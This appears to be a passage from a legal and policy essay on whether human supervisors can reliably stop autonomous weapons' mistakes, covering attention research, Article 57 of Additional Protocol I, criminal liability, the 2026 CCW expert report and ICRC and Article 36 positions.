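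Something like this happened in May 1999, when the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. According to Cummings's article, the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error. A supervisor comparing the bomb's course with those coordinates would have found nothing wrong. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator and the machine have unrelated information. This is more plausible when the operator relies on a camera and the machine on radio signals, as with the loitering munitions, provided the operator opens the camera picture.

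The formula also gives every wrongful attack the same weight, whether it destroys an empty truck or a passenger terminal. Supervisors might be better at catching the worst mistakes, if a terminal or a steeple is easier to recognise than a slightly unusual radar. They would then prevent a larger share of the harm than of the wrongful attacks. They could also prevent a smaller share, since the people most at risk may be indoors or just outside the picture.

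Having a supervisor may also change how commanders use the weapon. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarises the reasons. One is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. Another is that people check less carefully when they know others are checking.

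A commander might similarly send munitions over a town because someone will be watching them. In the example, the tired supervisor lets through 70% of wrong attacks. If having a supervisor leads the commander to use the weapon in ways that produce over 43% more wrong attacks before any veto, the supervisor does more harm than good. We can only guess how often commanders would do this, but Green (2022) makes a similar argument about government algorithms, that rules requiring human oversight create a "false sense of security" in adopting them. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

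### Compared with what?

Whether 1.4 wrongful attacks in 200 is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. Perfect supervision would let none through, and that is a reasonable standard for judging an official who promises that the operator will prevent mistakes. It is unworkable as a condition for using a weapon, because no weapon, autonomous or otherwise, would meet it.

An unsupervised version of the same weapon would make two wrongful attacks. The army therefore has a reason to keep the supervisor, as long as false vetoes and riskier use do not cancel the benefit. But the comparison assumes the weapon will be used, so it cannot show that using it is right.

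The natural comparison is with soldiers using ordinary weapons. If they got 2% of the same 200 attacks wrong, they would make four wrongful attacks, and the supervised weapon would look better. If they got 0.3% wrong, they would make 0.6 on average, and it would look worse. Cummings would require weapons that pursue moving or unexpected targets to perform significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, which she thought machine vision could not yet do in 2019. She called this a very high bar, though she also described people as very prone to error in real situations. In 1994, for example, the pilots of two American F-15s mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

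Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with IHL better than human soldiers can. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, an article in favour of prohibition, disputes that these weapons can follow rules more closely than people.

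Heller is right that anyone who cites human weakness as a reason to distrust supervisors must apply it to soldiers too. By the same standard, defenders of autonomous weapons cannot emphasize how badly people perform under pressure and then reassure critics that a person can veto an attack.

An equivalent weapon that needs human approval is a closer comparison for an autonomous weapon than the ordinary soldier is. Scharre makes this comparison and considers a radar-hunting drone that finds targets by itself but waits for permission to fire. Waiting removes the time limit from the formula. If the tired supervisor notices 60% of wrong attacks and approves the rest, 0.8 wrong attacks would go ahead instead of 1.4. But correct attacks may come late, or not at all if the enemy jams the radio link.

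These comparisons are fair only if they also account for how many attacks each option leads to. Scharre notes that crews must fire the HARM, a conventional anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an autonomous loitering munition, can search for over two and a half hours, so its users need only a rough idea of where radars might be. An army with Harpies will probably attack radars that it would otherwise have left alone, so it could hit more civilians than an army with HARMs even if its error rate were lower.

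## Whether the law requires someone able to stop an attack

In the argument from poor supervision, the safeguard against the weapon's mistakes is a human who can stop an attack. If IHL requires such a person, using a weapon whose supervisors usually fail may be unlawful even without a new treaty. Otherwise, the supervisor is a precaution that armies have chosen and could drop.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

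The dispute centres on Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has been joined by more than 170 states. Under the article, attackers must call off or pause an attack "if it becomes apparent" that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, that the target has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the treaty. But the ICRC's study of customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice, lists a similar duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

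If an operator opens the camera picture, sees the bus of evacuees beside the radar and realises that the harm would be excessive, the rule clearly requires them to press the key. The rule is much harder to apply to an operator who never opens the picture.

On one reading, the duty to stop an attack once a problem becomes apparent requires someone to be watching, because an army could otherwise avoid the duty by arranging for nothing to become apparent. Article 57 also opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which is hard to reconcile with launching six munitions and leaving them unmonitored. The article assigns the duties to verify targets and limit harm to those who plan or decide on an attack, but it doesn't specify who must cancel one. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, that duty falls mainly on the people who carry out the attack. When a munition selects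 its own target, nobody is in that role unless a supervisor fills it.

If the law does require someone able to stop an attack, a munition should break off its attack when jamming cuts its radio link, because nobody could then stop a mistake. The research on attention would also bear on whether a weapon is legal, since a supervisor who is present but notices almost nothing would not really meet the requirement.

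On the other reading, the duty binds only people who in fact learn of the problem, who must then do what they can. They might include the supervisor, a pilot passing overhead or an observer with a radio. If nobody learns of the problem, nobody has broken this particular rule. Military practice supports this view. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, and states have never treated artillery as unlawful for that reason.

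This narrower reading fits the words "if it becomes apparent" better. But the comparison with artillery gets weaker the longer a weapon searches. A shell lands within a minute or two on a spot that a person chose. The six munitions spend four hours searching for targets that nobody has picked, and the evacuees may not yet have boarded their bus when the commander launched the munitions. States' acceptance of shells is poor evidence that they would accept such munitions.

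Lawyers also have to settle who a problem must be apparent to. In the fourth hour, the fifth munition's camera is pointing at a passenger terminal, but the operator has not selected that camera. If only the operator's actual knowledge counts, the law would require less of operators who look less, and an army would benefit from keeping them ignorant. It seems better to ask what a reasonably attentive person at the console would have realised. But after three and a half uneventful hours on watch, a reasonably attentive person might well miss the problem too. A court could instead compare the operator with someone properly rested, but then most of the fault would lie with whoever drew up the schedule.

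A 1999 bombing shows how investigators have treated someone who saw the problem but had almost no time to react. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American weapons officer was guiding a bomb towards a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train appeared on the screen. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the officer had less than a second to react. A critic calculated that NATO had shown the video at several times its real speed. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal reported in 2000 that, even on the critic's figures, the officer probably had under seven or eight seconds. After the first bomb hit the train, the crew aimed a second at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the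 second bomb showed recklessness.

The committee excused a failure to stop when the crew hardly had time to react, but found the case harder once they had time to think. A supervisor who has seventeen seconds to act and still has to open a camera falls somewhere between the two.

### What feasible precautions require

Even if Article 57(2)(b) does not require a supervisor, the article's other duties might. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets and, when choosing weapons and methods, take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

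Under that definition, whether somebody has to watch depends on the situation. If the munitions can run with or without a supervisor, the radio link works and a trained operator is free, the commander would struggle to explain why supervision was not feasible. It may not be feasible if the enemy is jamming the link, or if a ship has seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

The same duty applies to how well the person watches. Mackworth's work on radar observers showed decades ago that a half-hour break could undo much of the decline in detection. If two operators are available, they can easily take turns. An army that knows this and still leaves one operator alone at the console for four hours has probably not taken every feasible precaution. A four-hour watch might be defensible in a battle with no operators to spare.

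The duty is weaker for equipment. Lawyers generally judge feasibility by what the attacker has available, and IHL does not oblige a state to buy the most precise weapons. A commander whose only console is poorly designed must use it as carefully as possible or choose another weapon, but does not have to obtain a better console. Anyone who wants to require a minimum warning time or a cap on munitions per operator therefore has a reason to seek new rules.

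Poor supervision also affects whether a commander may lawfully launch. Suppose two of the 200 attacks in the earlier example would hit a radar with civilians beside it. A commander who assumes the supervisor will stop nine in ten of those would expect 0.2 to go ahead. The tired supervisor in that example stops only 30%, so the expected number is 1.4, seven times as many. A commander who knows about the research cannot honestly use the lower figure when deciding whether the expected harm is excessive.

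So even on the narrow reading of Article 57(2)(b), evidence that supervisors fail increases what the law requires commanders to do beforehand. The United Kingdom's delegate made a compatible argument at the UN talks in September 2026, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate said that people judge an attack's expected effects, as Article 57 requires, and then carry out those judgments through measures to control the weapon and how and where they use it. The delegate warned that focusing on one person's responsibility at a single moment could lead governments to overlook the other measures.

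### When a supervisor could be guilty of a crime

A state can violate IHL without any individual committing a war crime, because most war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers intentionally directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. ICC judges have generally held that recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is not enough unless the statute provides otherwise. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks, which include reckless ones according to both the ICRC's commentary and the Yugoslavia tribunal. Neither standard covers ordinary carelessness.

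The ways in which supervisors miss errors therefore matter in court:

- An operator who overlooks the amber mark through a **vigilance decrement** never becomes aware of the risk. This is carelessness at most, and perhaps not even that.
- An operator with **automation bias** sees the terminal but sincerely believes the label "air-defence radar". An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent. The mistake does not have to be a reasonable one, though a court may doubt that anyone sincerely made a very unreasonable one.
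- **Complacency** is harder to classify. An operator who has stopped opening the camera picture has decided not to check, which could look reckless. But thirty correct dives in a row are a real reason to think that the risk is small, and recklessness requires knowing that the risk is serious.
- An operator who suspects the target is wrong and leaves the decision to the machine is the most exposed. That person knew of the danger and let the attack continue.

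Coco points out that trained pilots show automation bias, just as novices do. This would help a defendant by making the claim of a mistaken belief more credible, but it would hurt the army, which could no longer call the mistake unforeseeable.

When a supervisor with a veto fails to stop an attack, the failure is an omission, and criminal law usually punishes omissions only if the person had a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission, because its drafters could not agree on one. Additional Protocol I does require states to deal with breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the supervisor had such a duty, which depends on the disputed question of when Article 57(2)(b) applies. A prosecutor would not have to show this for an operator who approved the attack, because giving approval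 is an act that causes it.

Prosecuting the commander instead is difficult. The ICC can hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them. But that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake did not. A commander who sent munitions over a town knowing that they would hit civilians could still be directly guilty, but that knowledge would be hard to prove from a 1% error rate and an exhausted operator.

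National military law has lower thresholds. US service members, for example, can be punished for negligent dereliction of duty. But armed forces often handle targeting mistakes less formally. In 2015 a US gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building nearby and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people administratively and brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières and others objected that recklessness could be enough for a war crime. A supervisor who merely failed to stop a machine seems even less likely to face trial than a crew that fired on the wrong building themselves.

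### The moral crumple zone

An operator who escapes a war-crimes conviction can still be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can assign responsibility for an automated system's failure to a human who had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control-room operators received much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

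The safety driver in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a closer parallel to the operator at the console. The driver was behind the wheel of one of Uber's self-driving test cars to take over if the software made a mistake. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but that its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had the car's factory-fitted emergency braking turned off whenever its own system was driving, and it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

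The driver had been looking at a phone. The board named this as the probable cause and criticised Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

This driver did something wrong, since watching a television programme on a phone isn't a vigilance decrement. But Uber had created a job that required a person to stay alert for hours beside a machine that seldom needed help, and only the driver was criminally prosecuted.

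An army could do something similar with a supervisor. After the munition hits the airfield, investigators would find an alert in the log and see that nobody had selected the camera or pressed the key. This evidence points towards the operator, while evidence about shift patterns, the number of munitions and the choice of search area has to be found elsewhere and takes longer to collect. The operator might lose their career even though no court could convict anyone of a war crime.

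Critics of autonomous weapons often worry that nobody will be held responsible for what the weapons do, while Elish worries that the nearest person will be. Both can happen after the same attack, because courts, military inquiries and newspapers apply different standards. Adding a supervisor can make the problem worse by giving everyone else someone to blame. This is a reason to oppose supervisors who are there only as a formality, but a supervisor with enough time, information and rest could fairly bear some of the responsibility.

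### What the 2025 draft asked for

Governments could settle the argument about Article 57(2)(b) by agreeing on a new rule. The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been trying to write one since 2024 and had a fairly full draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), by 18 December 2025. Under this draft, people would have to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. States should do this through measures that include keeping the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limiting their targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and preventing them from significantly changing their own mission without human intervention.

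Under one measure, states should ensure that the weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has some means of destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy this measure by fitting each munition with a timer that destroys it after four hours, even if nobody could contact it before then. The timer would limit how long the munition could do damage, but it would not prevent an attack on the airfield in the fourth hour.

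A state that chose deactivation would need a way to switch the weapon off, but the draft did not require anyone to watch for a reason to do so. An unattended console with a working stop key would arguably be enough, although the word "timely" could imply more. Deactivation within ten minutes might be timely for a whole mission, but for a single dive it would have to come within seventeen seconds.

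The draft also addressed the attention problem directly, saying that states should take steps to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other provisions called for understandable interfaces, realistic testing and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. None of these provisions mentioned the vigilance decrement or limited shift length or the number of weapons per operator. An army could therefore train its operators to question the console's label but still assign them to watch it alone for twelve hours.

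### The dispute over constant control

In 2025 the group's chair asked governments whether people could exercise control before the weapon selects a target. If they can, setting limits before launch could be enough, but otherwise somebody has to remain able to intervene afterwards. The United Nations transcript of the debate in the first days of September 2026 shows that governments still disagreed widely.

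One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon. Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to mean constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. The delegate also thought such control impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person has no real chance to intervene. This is a good objection to a single rule for every weapon, but it is less persuasive for munitions that search for four hours, where a person has plenty of time to watch and, with a reasonable design, some time to act.

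Canada's delegate said people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack, through direct or indirect control, depending on the context. Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgment without continuous supervision, through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Bangladesh worried that a reference to indirect control might allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural".

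The ICRC's delegate agreed with several governments that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, although in 2019 the ICRC had treated supervision with the ability to intervene as an absolute minimum. People must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The delegate still regarded all the listed measures as compulsory, including the one on deactivation, but pointed out that this one required only that users be able to switch the weapon off. Canada, by contrast, said that the measures were not cumulative obligations.

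States also disagreed about the order of the words. Israel had objected to "human judgment and control" because the phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that a human keeps control of the weapon while it operates. It supported "control and human judgment" instead. The United Kingdom liked the change because some useful controls, such as limits built into the weapon, are not human. Greece and Panama preferred the original but accepted the new version for the sake of agreement.

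### What states adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the report covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the operator. The chair put on record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Placing a supervisor at the console therefore does not take the six munitions outside the report's scope. A sentry gun that can fire by itself might be covered even when its users have set it to wait for approval.

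Negotiators made many changes between the draft and the final report, particularly to three paragraphs. In the July 2026 version, paragraph 32 banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and set out the measures to achieve it. Paragraph 39(c) required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described all three as essential but also called for further restrictions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

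The final version omits the requirements in paragraph 39(c). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. The final version also leaves out references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and its scope is limited to IHL rather than international law in general. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told that later meeting that the group's report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

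Losing predictability and explainability matters because operators who cannot tell what a munition is likely to do next, or why it has chosen a radar, are less likely to spot a mistake before it dives. A general requirement that people can understand the weapon's effects might cover some of this, but a state could meet it by briefing commanders without changing the operators' console.

Paragraph 32 seems to have fared better. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate still listed it among the paragraphs that used the word "must" hours before adoption. Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. A ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would apply whether or not anyone was supervising them. Adding a supervisor could make such a weapon lawful only if the supervisor kept its effects within limits.

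The adopted text also kept the core of paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch says the text affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for complying with international law, and in den Bosch says it specifies how people exercise them. A measure on deactivation seems to have remained too. In its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked governments to keep the "ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. It did not mention that ability in its account of the cuts six days later. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch did not mention removing it either when he went through the main changes in a new draft on 3 September. Neither of them listed the measure against automation bias among the deletions.

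The December draft contained no duty to watch continuously, and the final negotiations moved away from one. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that these references set no standard beyond existing IHL and that the "must" paragraphs reflected only obligations each state already had. Its statement doesn't settle what the report means for everyone else, but Singapore and Israel had made much the same objection, and neither in den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch has described the adopted text as requiring constant supervision.

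The report adds no duty to watch, so the argument for such a duty still depends on Article 57 and on what is feasible in each attack. At the later meeting, Russia's delegate said that human control was important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide what form it takes. Austria's delegate regretted that a few governments had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The Review Conference

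The report is not a treaty. The experts recommended that the CCW's members endorse its elements at their Review Conference in November 2026 and decide how the work should continue. Austria and Human Rights Watch wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding agreement. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become the basis for such an agreement.

On 20 November the conference extended the expert group's drafting work to 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. JURIST attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that the conference left it to the experts to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any member can block a binding rule on supervision or one that allows control to end at launch.

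## How the ICRC and Article 36 use the evidence

Neither the ICRC nor Article 36 has a vote in the CCW, but governments there have borrowed much of their language. Both want a binding treaty, and both doubt that putting a person at a console is enough to keep a weapon under control. The ICRC based that doubt partly on research into how people fail when they supervise machines, while Article 36 started from what it means to control an attack and cited hardly any psychology.

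### The ICRC's 2019 findings on supervisors

In June 2018 the ICRC invited specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence to Geneva to discuss how people control autonomous machines in civilian life. Its paper on the subject followed in 2019 and set out the three conditions for real-time supervision described earlier: situation awareness, enough time and a means of intervening. The ICRC warned that supervision is still "not a panacea", because of automation bias, poor situation awareness and the moral buffer.

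Situation awareness is on the list of conditions, and poor situation awareness is on the list of problems. This looks like a mistake, since an operator who meets the conditions cannot lack it. But perhaps the conditions describe what the equipment and the job must make possible, and the problems describe what people then do. For example, a console can show where all six munitions are while its operator loses track of one of them.

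The evidence behind the warning is fairly thin. The ICRC cites Cummings's 2006 article, which covers the experiment with the faulty automated aid, and the air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft. It also cites an article on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, to show that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know what the aircraft is doing. None of this measures attention over a long watch. The ICRC mentions people's limited attention span and fatigue only when it explains why designers divide tasks between people and machines. Its doubts about supervisors concern trust, time and understanding, and have little to do with the vigilance decrement.

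One of its arguments applies even to a supervisor who never tires. To judge when to step in, a supervisor has to predict what the machine will do next, which requires a predictable environment. Engineers supervise robots in outer space and the deep sea, rather than control them directly, because signals take too long to arrive. A town is much less predictable than those environments. The operator of the six munitions may know exactly which radar signal triggers a dive but not where the bus of evacuees will be in ten minutes.

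The ICRC therefore thought it most effective to leave the choice of target with a person. For weapons that choose their own targets, it suggested a design in which the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack. For example, a munition could circle for a minute after finding a match before diving. This delay would give the operator time to act but would not keep them attentive.

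### Supervision as one safeguard among several

In their 2020 report for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues treated supervision as one of three kinds of control. The other two are restricting the weapon itself, for example its targets, area and duration, and controlling its surroundings by keeping civilians out. They recommended combining all three to reduce the weapon's unpredictability, or at least make up for it.

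The ICRC (2021) turned this into a proposal for law, having previously left open whether the limits it wanted should be legally binding. It asked for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on use near civilians. It also wanted "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

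The ICRC can consistently require human supervision and say that it often fails, just as cars must have brakes even though brakes do not prevent every crash. It is harder to say what "effective" supervision means, because the ICRC gave no maximum shift, no number of weapons per operator and no test that a state could use to show that its supervisors catch mistakes. The ICRC also asked more of supervisors while predicting that faster weapons, larger numbers of them and more artificial intelligence would leave operators less able to make sense of information, deliberate and act in time.

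The other limits partly resolve this. The ICRC pointed out that limits on targets, area and time also help the user understand the situation and keep a practical chance of intervening. If the six munitions could search for only half an hour, the shift would end at about the point where the performance of Mackworth's watchers began to decline. If they could search only where there were no civilians, the operator would have less to look for. Mistakes would be rarer, so the operator might catch a smaller share of them, but losing the operator altogether would also matter much less.

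If the other limits provide most of the protection, it is hard to see why supervision should be an "absolute minimum", as the ICRC called it in 2019. The ICRC has since softened that demand. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, dated December 2025, requires that people be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC bases this on the law on precautions, which requires what is feasible. It doesn't present it as a response to research on supervisors, and the paper never mentions automation bias or vigilance.

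An army might try to exploit that wording by buying a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then claiming that supervision was not feasible. The ICRC responds that if an attacker could feasibly use a different weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the attacker may have to do so. Likewise, when several autonomous weapons are available, the law may require the attacker to use the one that allows quick intervention.

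The evidence on supervisors could have changed the ICRC's advice here. A human veto makes a weapon safer only to the extent that people use it in time. In the earlier illustrative figures, halving the error rate did more good than adding a tired supervisor, so a commander who always preferred the weapon with the veto could choose the more dangerous one. The ICRC says only that the law "may in some circumstances" require that preference, which allows for such cases, but it gives commanders no way to work out how much safer a veto makes a weapon.

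### What the ban on unpredictable weapons rests on

The ICRC bases its case for banning unpredictable weapons on IHL's existing prohibition of weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, time or place of a strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. If they cannot understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do, the ICRC argues, they are using it without knowing what it will hit. It considers weapons that keep learning after launch, and some swarms, likely to fail this test.

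The ICRC's earlier example of the anti-radar weapon shows that knowing how the mechanism works is not enough. The proposed ban covers weapons that are unpredictable by design and those that become unpredictable because of where and how people use them.

Little of this depends on a supervisor, as the airfield attack shows. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to send an autonomous weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or to launch one without knowing what else might trigger a strike. By that reasoning, a commander who should have known that the airfield's radar resembled the stored signature acted unlawfully by launching the weapon. The commander might reply that the operator was there to stop any attack on the airfield. Evidence that operators miss such attacks would rebut this, but the ICRC hardly needs that evidence,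 because it holds that people must make the legal assessment before they activate the weapon.

### What the ban on targeting people rests on

The legal case for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's status depends on context and can change within seconds. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight become protected. States disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among those that read it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that read it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. The ICRC doubts that anyone could write a target profile that covers all these cases. It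 adds that using such weapons in large numbers could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that nobody will survive.

This argument has a gap when somebody is supervising the weapon. An operator with a good camera picture might see the soldier's raised hands and stop the attack. The ICRC needs to show that this would not happen often enough. It can do so largely by pointing to the lack of time, because even an alert operator who needs eighteen seconds to intervene cannot save a soldier who surrenders five seconds before impact. The vigilance decrement would matter more for a weapon that followed someone for several minutes before firing, since the operator would have time to act but might not be paying attention. The ICRC doesn't make this argument about vigilance, although it would strengthen the legal case.

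The ethical case does not depend on evidence about attention. In 2021 the ICRC objected to "death by algorithm", in which a machine kills someone because sensor data matched a general profile. It argued that morally responsible decisions to kill require people to deliberate, and that people can show restraint by sparing someone they could lawfully attack. An operator with a veto might catch mistakes reliably and still never deliberate about the people the weapon correctly identifies as enemy soldiers.

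Research on automation bias raises another problem for this position. An operator who approves every target without looking has not deliberated either, so if deliberation is what matters, the objection also applies to weapons used this way. The ICRC's proposed ban would not cover them, because a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous under its definition.

The ICRC also relies on the history of landmines. In 1996 states agreed on restrictions that included fencing and monitoring minefields to protect civilians. Most states soon judged these restrictions inadequate, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines. This is the closest the ICRC comes to a historical case of human vigilance failing as a safeguard. But it is weak evidence about operators at a console, because mines can stay active for years and the people monitoring a minefield cannot veto each explosion.

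In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gave further reasons unrelated to supervisors. Police might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which would probably breach human rights law, and armed groups, criminals or terrorists might get hold of them. The ICRC asked governments to add two provisions to the UN draft. One would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier UN drafts had included that restriction. The ICRC says it would prevent, for example, an attack on a civilian bus that had carried troops but had returned to purely civilian use before the strike.

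Neither provision concerns the supervisor. Nor would they protect the evacuees in the example, because the radar beside their bus is military by nature. The ICRC had recommended in 2025 that autonomous weapons be used only where there are no civilians. That limit would have protected the evacuees, but the ICRC did not propose adding it to the draft.

The case for the two bans therefore depends very little on vigilance. If supervisors never tired, the ICRC could make nearly the same case, though it would need a more careful answer to the objection that such supervisors could recognise surrender.

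The ICRC also rejects the comparison with human soldiers that Heller and others make. It says the proper comparison is between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who use weapons without choosing the specific targets. That is a fair correction, since people decide to launch both kinds of weapon. But the ICRC also asserts that autonomous weapons make people's difficulties worse, and it gives no error rates to support this. A commander can choose a specific target and still choose the wrong one, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed.

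### Article 36 and the fire button

Article 36 first set out its idea in response to British policy. A 2011 Ministry of Defence document described letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and said this could be entirely legal. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise meant little unless the government said what control involved. It wrote that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

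It proposed meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and planners know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested an object as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

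Article 36 (2014) gave the idea's best-known example. A person who pressed a fire button every time a light came on, with no other information, would be part of the system but would not control it in any meaningful sense. Article 36 (2015) repeated the point, which then became one of the two premises of the fullest account of the idea, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, wrote it as a briefing for the UN talks in April 2016. The first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in a substantive sense.

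This is an argument about what control means, and it would hold even if the light were always right. The person pressing the button would then never cause a wrongful attack, but would still not be deciding who gets attacked. Article 36 could therefore make the argument without citing experiments, and better targeting software would not answer it.

The operator at the console, who can call up a camera picture, might seem to meet the 2013 requirement for information. But in the experiment that Cummings describes, people had correct information in front of them and followed the machine anyway. The 2016 wording is stricter because it covers the person's awareness as well as what the equipment provides. An army could meet the information requirement by installing a screen, but it would need evidence about how its operators behave to show that they are aware.

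Roff and Moyes discuss the psychology only briefly. They warn that overconfidence in a system can produce bias, and they want interfaces designed for "the practical user" rather than an ideal user in a laboratory. They also want people to face consequences for failing to act as well as for acting. Such accountability might make operators more careful about following bad advice, since people in Cummings's simulated flights made fewer errors when they had to justify themselves. It would probably do little for someone whose attention has faded after three hours, and punishing that person would be hard to defend. Roff and Moyes partly allow for this by insisting that organisations share the responsibility and that officials apportion it fairly.

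### Why control attaches to individual attacks

Article 36 asks for human control over attacks, rather than over weapons or wars, because the main rules of IHL apply to attacks. Moyes sets out the reasoning in a paper for the organisation (Article 36, 2016). The law addresses people, not machines. It requires people to direct each attack at a specific military objective and to judge the advantage they expect from it in the circumstances at the time. Moyes infers that a machine cannot go from one attack to another without a person making a legal judgment about each and being able to act on it.

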